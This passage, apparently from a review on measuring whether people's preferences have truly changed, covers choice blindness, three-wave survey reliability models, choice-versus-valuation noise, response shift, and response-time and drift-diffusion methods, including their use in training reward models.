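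Choice blindness is a difficult case for the theory. Participants had looked at both faces seconds before and still lost track of which one they had chosen, so asking quickly is not enough. But they explained their choice while holding the wrong photograph, and under the theory we would expect them to describe it. If they had said what they liked while they were choosing, the later swap of photographs could not have affected their answer.

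### Asking for a reason and weighing the answer

Suppose an assistant receives an unexpected order for tea. Several precautions follow from this evidence, although no study cited here has tested them together:

1. It should first check for a slip, with a neutral question such as "Tea or coffee?" Once the user has justified the tea, the chance to find out may be gone.
2. It should ask at once, and about this order only. "What did you feel like just now?" asks for something the user probably attended to, while "What made you change?" asks for a theory.
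3. It should not tell the user that they have changed, or offer a reason for them to accept. As in *DRACULA*, it can ask the same question on both occasions and compare the answers itself.
4. It should keep dated records of what people say they want, because their memory of earlier preferences may adjust to fit their present ones. It should not show them the record before they have answered, since it could be wrong and they might adopt it.

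How much weight an answer deserves depends on how often people would give it if it were false. Take the earlier assumption that one unexpected order in six marks a lasting change and the rest are whims, slips or passing circumstances. Suppose that 60% of people whose preference has changed say "I've come to prefer tea", and 1% of them say "I pressed the wrong button". Among the others, suppose that 5% say they have come to prefer tea and 20% blame the button. Now suppose instead that half of the others justify the order by answering exactly as people with a changed preference would. The probability of a lasting change after each answer is then:

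| Answer | If people report accurately | If half of the others justify the order |
|---|---|---|
| "I've come to prefer tea" | 71% | 27% |
| "I pressed the wrong button" | 1% | 2% |

Justification makes the first answer nearly useless as evidence, since the probability before asking was already 17%, but it hardly affects the second. People who invent reasons usually invent ones that fit what they did, so an answer that disowns the choice is much harder to attribute to justification. Half is a guess, but not an extreme one, given that participants in the face experiments missed at least two-thirds of the swaps.

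Some reasons can be checked without relying on the person. An assistant can find out whether the café now serves instant coffee, or whether the user returns to their earlier choice once a cold has passed. A new goal is harder to verify, but it should affect other choices too. If the user who is cutting down on caffeine also turns down cola and accepts decaf, those choices support the reason, because it was not invented to explain them. Asking the user to predict these choices would be a weaker test, because Ericsson and Simon class answers about hypothetical situations among the reports least connected to what the person has actually thought.

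A false explanation for a choice can still deserve some weight if the person endorses the goal it names. Suppose a user orders tea by accident, explains it as an effort to cut down on caffeine, and then decides that cutting down is a good idea. The explanation now describes what the user wants, even though it isn't why they ordered tea. But people also endorsed faces and political opinions that experimenters had falsely presented as their own choices, so agreement in the moment is weak evidence. The assistant could ask again a week later, without mentioning tea or the earlier answer, though the political experiments suggest that even an opinion adopted this way can last that long.

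## Repeated ratings and valuations

A rating is easier to check than a reason given once, because the analyst can ask for the rating again and compare the answers. Suppose someone rates their usual coffee 8 out of 10 in spring and 6 in autumn. They may like it less, or they may have been just as likely to say 8 and then 6 on the same afternoon. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that with political survey data from only two dates, it is impossible to tell a real change of attitude from random fluctuation. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third date is enough, under certain assumptions.

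### Heise's three-wave method

Researchers put the same question to the same people in three waves, often a year or more apart. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, sets out the model behind the method. Each answer X is the sum of a true attitude T and an error e:

X = T + e.

Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, however far apart they are. Change builds up over time, so it lowers the correlation between the first and third waves more than the correlation between neighboring ones. Write ρ for reliability, and s₁₂ and s₂₃ for the correlations between true attitudes in neighboring waves. The observed correlations are then

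r₁₂ = ρ·s₁₂, r₂₃ = ρ·s₂₃, r₁₃ = ρ·s₁₂·s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

ρ = r₁₂·r₂₃ / r₁₃.

Suppose answers correlate 0.6 between neighboring waves and 0.5 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72. The true attitude correlates 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 between neighboring waves and 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69 between the first and third. An analyst who treated the 0.6 as the correlation between true attitudes would think attitudes much less stable than they are.

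These figures also help interpret a change in one person's rating. If the variance of a single rating is 1, changes between neighboring waves have a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Real changes in attitude account for 0.72 × 2 × (1 − 0.83) = 0.24 of this, or 30%. If ratings follow a normal distribution and the group's average has not moved, the best guess for someone whose rating fell by 2 points is that their attitude fell by 0.6 points. Between the first and third waves, the real share rises to 44% because attitudes have had more time to change, while the error in each rating is no larger.

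The correlations measure only whether people kept their positions relative to one another. If everyone's liking for coffee falls by two points, the true correlation stays at 1, so an analyst has to look at the averages too. To study one person, the analyst could have them rate a hundred foods on three dates and calculate the correlations across foods.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

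Heise's method assumes that reliability is the same in every wave, that errors in different waves are independent, and that the attitude in each wave depends on the past only through the attitude in the wave before. Each assumption can fail in a way that reproduces the example exactly:

| What happened | Reliability in waves 1, 2 and 3 | True correlation, neighboring waves | True correlation, waves 1 and 3 |
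|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| People answered more carefully in wave 2 | 0.50, 0.72, 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| People partly repeated their last answer from memory | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Attitudes changed a lot but tended to change back | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

In the second row, nobody's attitude changed. The formula still gives the right reliability for the middle wave, but it counts the poorer quality of the other two as change. Long mentions a variant that holds the amount of error constant instead of the reliability. That helps if people's true attitudes have spread out or converged, but not if people have become more careful.

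In the third row, memory raises the correlation between neighboring waves from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the correlation between the first and third at 0.5, which again looks like change. An error that someone makes in every wave, such as favoring high numbers, instead raises all three correlations equally and makes attitudes look more stable than they are. Long expects correlated errors mainly to make attitudes look too stable, but admits that their effect is hard to predict.

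The last row describes people who go off coffee for a while and then return to it. Heise's method counts much of this real movement as error, so it makes the question look less reliable and the attitude more stable than they are. This may not matter to an analyst who cares only about lasting changes, but it matters to Long, who studies whether people's use of news media changes. He cites a meta-analysis of 33 three-wave panels that estimated the stability of media use at about 0.9, yet other studies find that changes in media use accompany changes in political polarization and participation.

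Long suggests testing the third assumption by predicting the third answer from the first two. If the first answer still improves the prediction when the second is included, he concludes that the assumption is false. But measurement error alone produces this result, because the first answer helps to correct the error in the second. In the top row of the table, where the assumption holds, the first answer gets a weight of 0.22 and the second 0.47. So the test cannot show that the assumption is false unless the answers are nearly free of error.

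However, *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that even minor violations of this assumption can badly bias the estimated reliability, and that the estimates vary widely from sample to sample when attitudes are unstable. Coarse scales also cause bias. According to research Long cites, the usual correlations understate reliability by about 0.1 when a question has fewer than about 16 possible answers. More waves help, but models that allow for correlated errors need at least four, and preferably five or more.

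### Converse and Achen on unstable opinions

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what unstable answers mean. Interviewers asked the same Americans about political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people switched sides between interviews. If opinions had changed gradually, answers four years apart would have been less correlated than answers two years apart, but the correlations were typically just as high. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues. In his model, some people hold a firm view that never changes, and the rest pick an answer at random each time, which he called "nonattitudes".

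Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much survey error came from vague questions and response categories. He applied the estimates to the main earlier study and found that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in respondents' answers. On this account, most citizens have stable opinions that surveys measure badly.

A simple case shows why the dispute was hard to settle. Suppose that people divide evenly on a yes-or-no question and that their answers correlate 0.4 between any two waves. Heise's formulas give a reliability of 0.4 and a true correlation of 1, which implies that opinions are stable and the question measures them poorly. But the correlations would be the same if 40% of people had firm opinions and 60% tossed a coin in each wave. Complete answers from three waves would not distinguish these explanations. If everyone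 has an opinion and gives the wrong answer 18% of the time, 55% of people will give the same answer in all three waves, and the coin-tossing model also predicts 55%. The predictions differ only with more waves. After ten, the coin-tossing model predicts that 40% of people will have given the same answer every time, compared with 13% under the equal-error model.

Long reports that a model with correlated errors later led Achen to question his earlier claims of very high stability. Zaller and Feldman objected that "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variation. They proposed that people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever comes to mind.

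Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that neither respondents nor questions are the main cause of unstable survey answers. In 53 surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice within minutes, with other questions in between. Most questions were about pairs of candidates described by a list of attributes. On average, 23% of people changed their answer. Opinions can hardly have changed in that time, so nearly all of these changes are noise. In a 1948 panel, between 11% and 33% of people had changed their reported vote choice after a month, so a month's delay may have added little to the noise.

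Several of Jenke and King's experiments bear on the older explanations. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey did not measurably reduce instability. Showing people the same prompt both times a question was asked should have brought the same considerations to mind, but it had no measurable effect either. People who had only two seconds to answer did no better than chance, but among people free to take their time, instability leveled off at 22% after about ten seconds. Jenke and King conclude that some randomness is intrinsic to human decisions. To show this directly, they told people that one candidate had, for example, a three-in-four chance of being the better one for them, and asked them to vote in several such contests. The best policy is always to choose the candidate more likely to be better, but across eight surveys about half the participants did not.

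That last result could also mean that people who split their votes were hedging on purpose. One of Jenke and King's findings partly supports Achen. Instability was close to zero when they asked people their gender, but 53% for a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. A seven-point scale gives people more ways to be inconsistent, so that figure is not comparable with the 23%. Jenke and King also advise writing simpler questions. There is some support for Converse too, because instability is lower among voters who understand an issue in the same way as their party does.

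On present evidence, most short-term instability is noise around something fairly stable, and the amount of noise depends on both the person and the question. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compared two explanations of how people's answers change, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. If people keep revising their views, their latest answer should best predict the next one, whereas if their views are settled, an older answer should predict it about as well. The results were mixed but somewhat favored settled views. Panels that last only a few years may miss slow change, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)* draws on six long-running panels and argues that a model of attitudes has to allow for change throughout life.

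### Asking twice in each wave

Jenke and King recommend that researchers ask their most important question twice in the same survey. For yes-or-no answers, the analyst can then use the formula for repeated choices. If 23% of people change their answer within minutes and 30% change it between two surveys a year apart, the share whose preference differs between the surveys is only (0.30 − 0.23) / (1 − 2 × 0.23), or 13%.

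The equivalent for ratings is also short. If errors are independent, the correlation between two ratings from the same session is the reliability in that session. Dividing the correlation between two sessions by the geometric mean of their reliabilities gives the true correlation:

s₁₂ = r₁₂ / √(ρ₁·ρ₂).

This method needs only two waves and no assumption about how attitudes change, and it distinguishes the four rows of the earlier table. Duplicates that correlate 0.72 in both waves imply a true correlation of 0.6 / 0.72 = 0.83. Duplicates that correlate 0.50 in the first wave and 0.72 in the second imply 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so only the care people took in answering has changed. If duplicates correlate 0.90 in both waves, the true correlation is 0.67. If they correlate 0.50 in both, the formula gives 1.2, which is impossible and is a sign that errors have carried over from one wave to the next.

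In *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019), Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv argued for duplicate measures, using data from repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. One of their examples is the finding that women enter competitions less often than men, even after researchers control for overconfidence and attitudes to risk. The remaining gap had suggested a separate dislike of competition. But controlling for risk attitude with one noisy measure removes only part of its influence. When Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv controlled for several measures of each trait, the gap largely disappeared. Similarly, if an analyst controls for last year's preference with a single noisy rating, anything related to that preference may appear to have caused a change.

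Duplicate ratings have the same two weaknesses as repeated choices. People may copy their first answer, and a mood may last for the whole session. On copying, Jenke and King cite a study of 9,472 people in which nobody mentioned having seen a question twice, although people may notice a repeat without mentioning it.

### When choices and valuations disagree

Sometimes an analyst has a choice from one date and a valuation from another. A shopper who chose the cheaper of two coffee machines in spring may say in autumn that the more expensive one is worth the extra money. Before concluding that the shopper's preference changed, the analyst needs to know how often the two methods disagree when preferences are stable.

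For decades researchers have found that people seem more cautious when they choose between gambles than when they put values on them, and many concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out how much disagreement noise alone can create. Suppose half of a group prefers a sum of cash to a lottery ticket, and the other half prefers the ticket. Those who prefer the cash always choose it, but their valuations are so noisy that only half of them value the ticket below the cash. Those who prefer the ticket always value it above the cash, but choose at random. Then 75% of the group chooses the cash, while only 25% values the ticket below it, although nobody's preference changes between the two tasks. This gap of 50 percentage points is the largest that symmetric noise can create.

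Stronger assumptions still leave a wide range of percentages compatible with stable preferences. If tastes are spread symmetrically around their average and noise is unrelated to taste, the two percentages need only fall on the same side of 50%. Half of all possible pairs do, including 51% and 99%.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested 323 experiments from earlier studies and 424 from two recent ones. The table shows the share of experiments in which they could reject stable preferences, given each assumption about noise:

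| Assumption | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise is identical in choices and valuations | 67% | 55% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to taste, and tastes are symmetric | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to taste | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

The first row is the test that researchers had traditionally used. Most of its rejections depend on an assumption for which nobody had evidence.

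This does not prove that preferences were stable, because the weaker tests can miss real differences. The researchers' more powerful test on linked data rejected stable preferences far more often, but the differences had no consistent direction. People appeared more cautious in their choices in about half the groups of experiments and in their valuations in the other half. The valuations were also skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean, although this test assumes normal distributions.

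Their theory also implies that a person's choices and valuations can disagree even when the preference hasn't changed. Suppose someone values a ticket at exactly $14 when most people value it at about $10. An unusually high valuation probably includes some upward error, so the person's true value is likely to be lower. Offered the ticket or $14, they will take the cash more than half the time, even though their valuation implies indifference. An analyst could easily mistake this for a loss of interest in the ticket since the valuation. It is safer to compare choices with choices and valuations with valuations.

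### Hypothetical answers, shifting scales and the effect of asking

Ratings and valuations are also prone to systematic biases, which asking twice does not expose.

People often say they would pay more than they actually do. A 2005 meta-analysis of this hypothetical bias by Murphy, Allen and colleagues covered 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, and the mean was about 2.6 because a few studies found very large overstatements. The bias does little harm when an analyst compares hypothetical answers from two dates, since a constant ratio cancels out, but it distorts comparisons between a hypothetical answer and a real payment. If someone says in spring that they would pay $13.50 for a bag of coffee and in autumn, when actually buying, refuses to pay more than $10, the median bias would produce that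 26% fall with no change in preference.

A person's use of the scale can also change, which health researchers call response shift. Someone who rated their local café's coffee 8 might rate it 6 after a month in Rome, even though they enjoy it as much as before, because they now keep 8 for something better. Researchers often test for this by asking people to re-rate their earlier state by their present standards. If the coffee drinker now also gives a 6 to the coffee they drank before the trip, only their use of the scale has changed. In a 2006 meta-analysis of patients' ratings of their health, Schwartz, Bode and colleagues found mostly small shifts, from 0.08 standard deviations for pain to 0.32 for fatigue.

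The retrospective test has a serious weakness because it relies on memory. The students in the busing experiment remembered their old opinions as matching their new ones. Someone who now likes the café's coffee less may "remember" that it was only ever a 6, and the real change will then look like a change in the scale. Another check is to include items whose value to the person should not have changed. If ratings of tea, bread and chocolate have all dropped by two points along with coffee, a shifted scale is the more likely explanation. Rankings avoid the problem, because a change in how someone uses numbers cannot reverse the order of two items.

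Health researchers use the term response shift both for changes in how patients use the numbers and for changes in what patients care about, such as when family becomes more important to them than physical fitness. The second kind is a preference change, so an analyst who removes all response shift from a set of ratings may remove the change they were looking for.

Finally, asking people a question can change what they do afterwards. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Wood, Conner and colleagues combined 116 tests in which researchers asked some people whether they intended or expected to do something, then compared their later behavior with that of people who had not been asked. They found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In another meta-analysis that year, Wilding, Conner and colleagues found an average of 0.14. If half of people would have done the thing anyway, these effects would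 raise the proportion to roughly 60% and 56%, respectively.

Being in a survey can also change people's later answers. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) found convincing evidence of this for at least some of the survey's questions in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*. The usual safeguard is to compare people who have answered before with similar people answering for the first time on the same date. If their answers differ, the earlier interview may be the cause. An assistant that serves one user has no such comparison group, but it can ask about a random selection of topics and see whether the user's behavior changes more on those than on the others.

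### Preferences that form during questioning

All the methods so far assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it, but many psychologists think that people often form preferences on the spot. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that the preferences people express depend on whether they choose, rate or set a price. People also favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference affects how it forms.

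In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) apply this idea to AI shopping assistants. They divide a product's features into three types by what a buyer needs before forming a preference. For search features, such as price, a question is enough. For experience features, the buyer has to see examples. For credence features, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric, the buyer needs an explanation.

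In a test of the scheme, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with.

The researchers then built simulated shoppers who start with preferences about only a few features and acquire more when an assistant gives the right kind of help. At the end, the shopper picks one of five recommended items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had their full preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had five turns of conversation to bring them out. None of the five language models tested exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. The assistants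 could usually find suitable products. They failed mainly because they taught the shoppers too little or described the products too poorly for the shoppers to recognize the right one.

This model is less radical than its description in one respect, because each simulated shopper has a hidden target item that fixes what the shopper will prefer on every feature. The conversation therefore reveals preferences to the shopper but does not determine them. Saracay and colleagues also assume that a preference never changes once it has formed, though they acknowledge that real preferences may change. In the human study, a participant counted as having formed a preference if they typed anything in reply. Given how readily people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had not made, a preference identified this way may not last until the next day.

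If people form preferences while answering, it is less clear what "noise" refers to. In Heise's model, error is the distance between an answer and the true attitude. An analyst can define the true attitude as the average answer a person would give if they were asked the same question many times with no memory of it. Under that definition everyone has a true attitude, including Converse's coin-tossers, whose average lies halfway between yes and no. A true attitude in this sense describes how someone tends to answer, whether or not they have a preference. Jenke and King likewise observe that survey answers look the same whether people consult a lasting preference or form a judgment when they need one.

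This affects how an analyst should interpret a change that follows an explanation. Suppose shoppers rate a set of fabrics before learning about them, just afterwards, and again a month later. The ratings correlate 0.3 between the first and second dates, 0.7 between the second and third, and 0.3 between the first and third. Heise's formulas give a reliability of 0.7 and a true correlation of 0.43 from before the explanation to just after it, and 1 over the following month. These results could mean that preferences changed a lot and then stayed stable. The ratings fit equally well if the first ones were close to random, with a reliability of 0.13, and the explanation made weak preferences firm.

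Having each shopper rate twice on the first date can tell these cases apart. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, the shoppers had definite preferences and gave them up, so their old purchases show what they used to want. If the ratings correlate at 0.13, the shoppers had almost no preference about fabric, and their old purchases are weak evidence of what they wanted then or want now. A low correlation is more trustworthy than a high one, because a shopper who forms a preference while giving the first rating will repeat it in the second and appear to have had it all along.

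## Response times and bodily signals

An analyst has to ask for a rating, but many websites, apps and laboratory experiments already record response times, the time between a question appearing and the person answering it. Response times can help reveal preferences because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Psychologists call this the chronometric effect. They have documented it for judgments with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for preferences, such as favorite colors, gambles, and choices between money now and later.

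### A theorem about fast and slow choices

In *Time will tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer show that response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. In their model, each time a person chooses between options x and y, they act on a momentary difference V, which is the true difference in reward, Δu, plus an error that averages zero. They take x if V is positive and y if it is negative. The theorem adds one main assumption, that the person decides faster the further V is from zero. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster, only that the relationship is the same for both options.

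Suppose the person chooses x with probability p. Write F_x(t) for the share of x choices made by time t, and F_y(t) for the share of y choices. If

(1 − p)·F_y(t) ≤ p·F_x(t) for every t,

then every model of this kind that fits the data gives x at least as high a reward as y. If the inequality is also strict at some t, x has the higher reward.

This means that, for any cutoff time, x must be at least as common as y among the choices made by then. An overall majority for x is not enough, because y might still be more common among the fast choices.

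The proof is short. The choices made by time t are those in which V exceeded a certain size, so the condition means that V exceeds any given size at least as often in favor of x as in favor of y. The average of V can be written as

average V = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.

The expression in brackets is never negative, so neither is the average, which is Δu.

This helps in the earlier example, where the lottery ticket was worth exactly $10 on both dates. In the second month, the person took $11 in cash only 40% of the time, because the error was +$2 six times in ten and −$3 otherwise. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the person had come to prefer the ticket. But the momentary difference was $4 whenever the person took the cash and only $1 whenever they took the ticket, so the cash choices were faster. Cash is therefore ahead early and the ticket is ahead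 at the end. The condition fails for both options, so the analyst draws no conclusion. In the first month, cash is ahead throughout, and the analyst correctly concludes that the person prefers it.

The theorem can reveal a change of preference only if its condition holds for one option in the first period and for the other in the second. It cannot show that a preference has merely weakened, as the commuter's may have when train journeys fell from 90% to 60%.

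A second result in the paper can help with that, if the errors are symmetric. Let θ be the time by which half of all occasions have ended in a choice of x, so that p·F_x(θ) = ½. This is the response time that corresponds to the true difference Δu. For the commuter, θ is the 56th percentile of the times for train choices in spring and the 83rd in autumn. If θ is the same in both seasons, the preference is equally strong and the errors have grown. If θ is longer in autumn, the preference has weakened. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this method to compare pairs of options, not dates. Comparing dates also requires that the commuter takes equally long to decide in both seasons when the difference is the same, which may not hold if the commuter has grown careless.

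### Testing the theorem on real choices

The first test of the method used an experiment in which 31 people chose repeatedly among 17 snacks. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that slightly more than 60% of the choices revealed a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. The method could not identify a preference from the rest.

The researchers then assumed symmetric noise and tried to predict choices they had not used. They took only each person's choices between one reference snack and the others, ranked all the snacks by θ, and predicted the remaining choices from the ranking. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, repeated the exercise with two sets of choices between gambles. The table gives the share of predictions that were right:

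| Choices | Method with response times | Best standard method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Snacks, 31 people | 81% | 74% |
| Gambles, 60 people | 76% | 60% |
| Gambles, 30 people | 72% | 59% |

Some snack predictions didn't require response times. Someone who prefers chips to the reference snack and the reference snack to nuts should prefer chips to nuts. Where this reasoning gave no answer, the method was right about 65% of the time. Benkert and colleagues found that accuracy rose toward 100% as they restricted the predictions to pairs with larger gaps in θ. Small gaps are weaker evidence of a preference because they may reflect how easy two snacks are to compare.

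The advantage of using response times also depended on the task. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would choose each gamble, which required a stronger assumption about the noise, response times no longer gave consistently better results. In the 60-person data, predictions based on response times were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for the best standard model. The method also needs many repetitions. People in that experiment faced each pair 48 times, 12 in each of four conditions.

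Some people usually choose gamble A over B, B over C, and C over A. Economists had long disagreed about whether such cycles reflect real preferences or only errors. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) extended the theorem to allow for circular preferences and applied it to the same two sets of gambles. Among the cycles of options for which the method revealed preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were genuinely circular. An analyst could use the same approach to test whether a reversal between two dates is genuine, given enough repetitions at each date.

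The theorem accounts for noise but not bias, because it assumes that errors average zero. A customer who always orders from the first page of the menu will order quickly and consistently, so the condition will wrongly indicate a preference for whatever is printed there. Slips are also a problem, because the theorem treats every fast decision as a sign of a large momentary difference, while *Error Prone Inference from Response Time* warns that fast decisions are more likely to be mistakes.

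### The drift-diffusion model

The theorem says little about why the commuter's choices became less consistent. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, says more because it describes how a decision unfolds. While a person considers options A and B, evidence accumulates at an average rate v, which is positive if it favors A. Random noise of size σ pushes the total up and down along the way. The person chooses A when the total reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. Then

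P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²)),

mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av/σ²).

The first formula is the noisy-choice model again, with β·Δu = 2av/σ². If evidence accumulates in proportion to the preference, so that v = κ·Δu, then β = 2aκ/σ². The rationality coefficient β therefore depends on how much evidence the person waits for (a), how efficiently they take it in (κ), and how noisy the evidence is (σ).

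Suppose the commuter chooses between train and car each morning in an app that records the time. These explanations for the fall from 90% to 60% fit the choices equally well, but they predict different decision times:

| | a | v | σ | Chance of taking the train | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Autumn, if the preference has weakened | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
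| Autumn, if the commuter has grown careless | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1 | 60% | 0.03 |
| Autumn, if the evidence has become noisier | 1 | 1.10 | 2.33 | 60% | 0.18 |

Someone with a weaker preference takes longer because the evidence builds slowly, while someone careless stops after very little evidence.

The analyst can also calculate both a and v from the data. Set σ to 1, write T for the mean decision time and L for ln(P/(1−P)), and the two formulas give

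a² = L·T / (2(2P − 1)) and v² = L·(2P − 1) / (2T).

If autumn decisions take 0.5 on average, a is 0.71 and v is 0.28. In that case, the commuter has become somewhat less careful, but their preference, or the attention behind it, has weakened a lot.

### What the model cannot separate

Multiplying a, v and σ by the same number changes neither the choices nor the response times, so the data determine only the ratios a/σ and v/σ. In the last row of the table, only the noise increased. An analyst who assumes that σ is still 1 will calculate that v fell from 1.10 to 0.47 and a from 1 to 0.43, and will wrongly conclude that the preference weakened.

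The rate v also depends on both preference and attention. If the commuter is reading messages while choosing, κ falls, and the data look the same as if the commuter cared less about the train. Varying the options can help, as it did with choices alone, because a general drop in attention leaves the relative weights of time and cost unchanged.

Recorded response times include the time people take to read the options and press a button, as well as the time they take to decide. A new phone or a redesigned screen can change this "non-decision time". Researchers can estimate it, but they need more data.

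Decision times vary a lot even when nothing changes. In the example, their standard deviation is 0.55 in spring and would be 0.80 in autumn if the preference had weakened. The analyst would need about 110 decisions per season for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the mean from 0.73 to 0.99 at the usual 5% significance level, but a season has only about 65 working days. The drop to 0.03 would be obvious within a week or two.

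People also adjust their barriers. Someone who no longer cares much whether they take the train has little reason to deliberate. If v falls to 0.41 and a to 0.5, the commuter still takes the train 60% of the time but decides in 0.25 instead of 0.73. Faster decisions therefore do not rule out a weaker preference, and the analyst has to estimate both v and a. The faster answers of the least stable group in the kidney-allocation study are ambiguous for the same reason. Barriers may also move closer together during a decision as the person tires of deliberating. The formulas above then no longer hold, but *Time will tell* proves that such a person's data still satisfy its condition.

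### Surveys and defaults

Response times can reveal differences among people who all give the same answer. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) ranked such people by how quickly they chose and used the ranking to predict their choices in other problems. Response times also helped predict whether a person would reverse a decision when the same problem came up again. When someone reverses a choice they first made slowly, they may therefore have been nearly indifferent between the options rather than have changed their preference.

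Benkert and colleagues used response times to correct for the bias that default options introduce into choices. In an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, about 600 people said whether they would get vaccinated. One group saw "no appointment" already selected, another saw an appointment already selected, and a third had no default. The researchers assumed that the two defaults push an undecided person equally hard in opposite directions, and that such a person takes equally long to accept either one. They then looked for the response time at which the two groups with defaults imply the same share of people who truly prefer not to be vaccinated.

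That share came out at 33.8%. In the group without a default, 33.5% chose to remain unvaccinated, compared with 34.2% and 30.3% in the two groups with defaults, which average 32.3%. Because the defaults had little effect, any reasonable method would have come close. When the researchers resampled the data, the response-time method was the most accurate of three methods in 55% of samples.

The restaurant with desserts on its first page could use this approach by printing some menus with desserts at the back. If diners' orders and response times implied the same underlying share of dessert lovers with both menus, only the bias would have changed. This would work for a group of diners, but one regular customer would need to order many times from each menu.

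In *Who Likes It More?*, Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) extend these methods to large surveys. They use response times to rank how strongly different groups hold a preference and to estimate how far response bias distorts the groups' answers.

### Response times in preference-learning algorithms

AI researchers have begun to add response times to the comparisons that train reward models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) does so with a drift-diffusion model. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) covers a wider class of decision models and shows that its estimates improve quickly with more data.

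Response times are especially useful when different people's answers are pooled. Suppose 40% of raters strongly prefer answer A (v = 3) and 60% mildly prefer answer B (v = −1), with a and σ at 1. The average preference is 0.6 in favor of A, but A wins only 47% of the comparisons, so choices alone would suggest that raters prefer B on average. The supporters of A respond in an average time of 0.33, compared with 0.76 for the supporters of B, which shows that they feel more strongly.

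Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that an analyst can recover the average preference from such data even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. In their tests on simulated data and on real choices between earlier and later payments, adding more data eventually stopped reducing the choice-only method's error, while their method did nearly as well as one given the barrier in advance. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a reward model to people whose preferences were not in its training data, and proves that this is not always possible from choices alone.

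The same mathematics could apply to one person whose preference varies from day to day, with days in place of raters. But the result depends on what the method assumes about the barrier. Dividing the difference between the shares of A and B choices by the mean decision time gives v/a, which is 0.8/0.73, or 1.10, for the commuter in spring and about 6 for the careless commuter in autumn. An algorithm that assumes a fixed barrier would estimate that the commuter's preference for the train had become more than five times as strong, although it had not changed.

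*In-Context Reward Adaptation* fixes the barriers at ±½. Echenique and colleagues estimate the barrier from the data instead, and an analyst could do so separately for each season. Their estimate depends mostly on the fastest responses, since people with distant barriers almost never answer immediately. These fast responses are also the most likely to be slips.

Evidence from real annotators is less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank each annotator's comparisons by speed and train a model to treat faster answers as stronger preferences. With simulated response times, the method matched the standard one with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. But response times were not a useful signal in MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The workers had also rated the texts and written justifications, and the time this took may have obscured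 how long they spent on the choice itself. Agreement among four annotators was a better signal and raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

### Reverse inference

Reverse inference, or reasoning from a signal back to the mental state behind it, goes wrong when several states produce the same signal. Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr (2015) showed this for response times in *Rethinking fast and slow*. Some psychologists had found that generous choices were faster than selfish ones and concluded that people are generous by instinct. Krajbich and colleagues could reproduce, remove or reverse that pattern by changing the amounts of money at stake. People chose quickly when the choice was easy, whether or not they chose generously.

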